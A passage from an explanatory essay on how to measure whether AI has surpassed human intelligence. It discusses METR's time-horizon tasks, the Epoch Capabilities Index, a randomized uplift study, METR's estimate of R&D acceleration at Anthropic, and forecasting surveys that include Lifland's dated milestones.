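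METR has responded by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. In its November 2026 update, summarised in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". One reason is that somebody has to find people who will spend weeks on a task so that METR can time them.

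A big advantage of time horizons is that people who know nothing about AI can understand the unit. But no point on the scale marks human level, because people can work on projects for decades. We can use METR's curve to estimate when AI will complete half of year-long software tasks, but not when it will surpass the people who do them.

### An index of models

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, according to Epoch's newsletter. The index is useful for following progress over years in which old benchmarks become too easy, and nobody has to choose a pass mark. But the scale isn't defined in relation to people, so a score of 174 is neither above nor below human level.

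One could try to add a human line to the index by finding the level of performance that counts as good enough at some job. Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. At least for Epoch's kind of work, the human line would therefore be above the current record, but the index can't show how far above.

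Lewis (2026) raises a more basic problem in *General capability*. Each degree on a thermometer represents roughly the same amount of heat wherever one starts, but nobody knows whether a rise from 150 to 160 on an AI index is as large an improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. If the scores only rank the models, they can show which of two is better but not whether progress is speeding up, which many people want to know.

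### Effects on research and the economy

If what matters is AI's effect on the world, one could measure that effect directly. In the pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and had them spend eight hours making a training program run faster. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the Opus group got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because assignment was random, it is fairly safe to attribute the difference to the model. But the study compares only two models on a single task, and it doesn't measure whether either is better than the researchers who used it.

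METR has also tried to measure the effect on a whole company. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR concluded that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. The estimate is partly about progress on Epoch's index, so Lewis's doubt about the size of the index's units applies here too. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors.

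Economic figures are easier to get, but they are a poor guide to whether machines or people are more intelligent. Spreadsheets made accountants far more productive without being smarter than any of them. A machine could be better than every accountant and still have little economic effect for years if regulators or clients insisted on a human signature. In 2024 Legg expected AGI soon but thought that its practical use was "decades away", because costs had to fall and robots had to improve. A question about employment is therefore useful for planning for unemployment, but economic figures reflect machines' abilities only late and imprecisely.

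### Do precise questions miss the point?

A critic could accept all this and still object that people who ask when AI will surpass human intelligence are worried or excited about a change in the human condition, but get an answer about software tasks or number theory papers. Epoch AI's review of forecasts for 2025 somewhat supports this objection.

The survey behind it asked 421 people to predict results on five benchmarks, the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its models, AI companies' revenue and public concern about AI. The median forecasts for benchmarks were accurate. For example, forecasters expected 40% on a set of very hard mathematics problems, and the best model scored 40.7%. They did much worse on revenue, expecting OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined $16 billion a year when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

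The respondents had also said when they expected high-level machine intelligence. Those who expected it by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later. The second group did very slightly better, but chance could explain the difference. So a year of precise questions with clear answers provided almost no evidence of which group was right about when high-level machine intelligence will arrive.

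This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two groups weren't far apart. Nine out of ten respondents expected such machines by 2040, so the survey mostly compared people who expect a revolution within five years with people who expect one within fifteen. Few real sceptics took part. One year is also a short time to tell these views apart.

The choice of questions matters more. Epoch's review points out that people can expect late dates without expecting slow progress on benchmarks, because they may think benchmarks have little to do with replacing human workers. Erdil differs importantly on this point from Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario and expects much earlier dates, so asking them about benchmark scores won't reveal who is right. In 2025 the AI researcher Matthew Barnett proposed a better test, based on economic growth. He expected *AI 2027* to look about right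 until around 2029 to anyone going by general impressions, but predicted that American economic growth wouldn't exceed 15% in any year up to then. A forecaster who expects an explosion in 2028 should be willing to bet against him.

The critic is right that no single precise question captures the vague one, so it makes sense to ask several. A forecaster can choose a few events that differ in which people AI is compared with, which tasks they do and how long the work takes, define each event in advance, and give a date or a probability for each. Some of the forecasts should be checkable within a year or two, so that others can judge the forecaster's accuracy, and some should concern questions that people with different views of the future would answer differently.

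Lifland has published dates that show what a restated prediction can look like. With his median estimates as inputs, his model of AI progress produced an automated programmer in May 2031, a superhuman AI researcher in March 2032 and superintelligence in July 2034. (These aren't quite his median dates, because a model with median inputs doesn't always give the median result.) If asked when AI will surpass human intelligence, he could answer "between 2031 and 2034, depending on what you mean", and then say which meaning goes with which year. The three-year range comes only from the different definitions, and his uncertainty about each date would widen it. Someone who thinks he is wrong could then say which of the three events will come later, or won't come at all.
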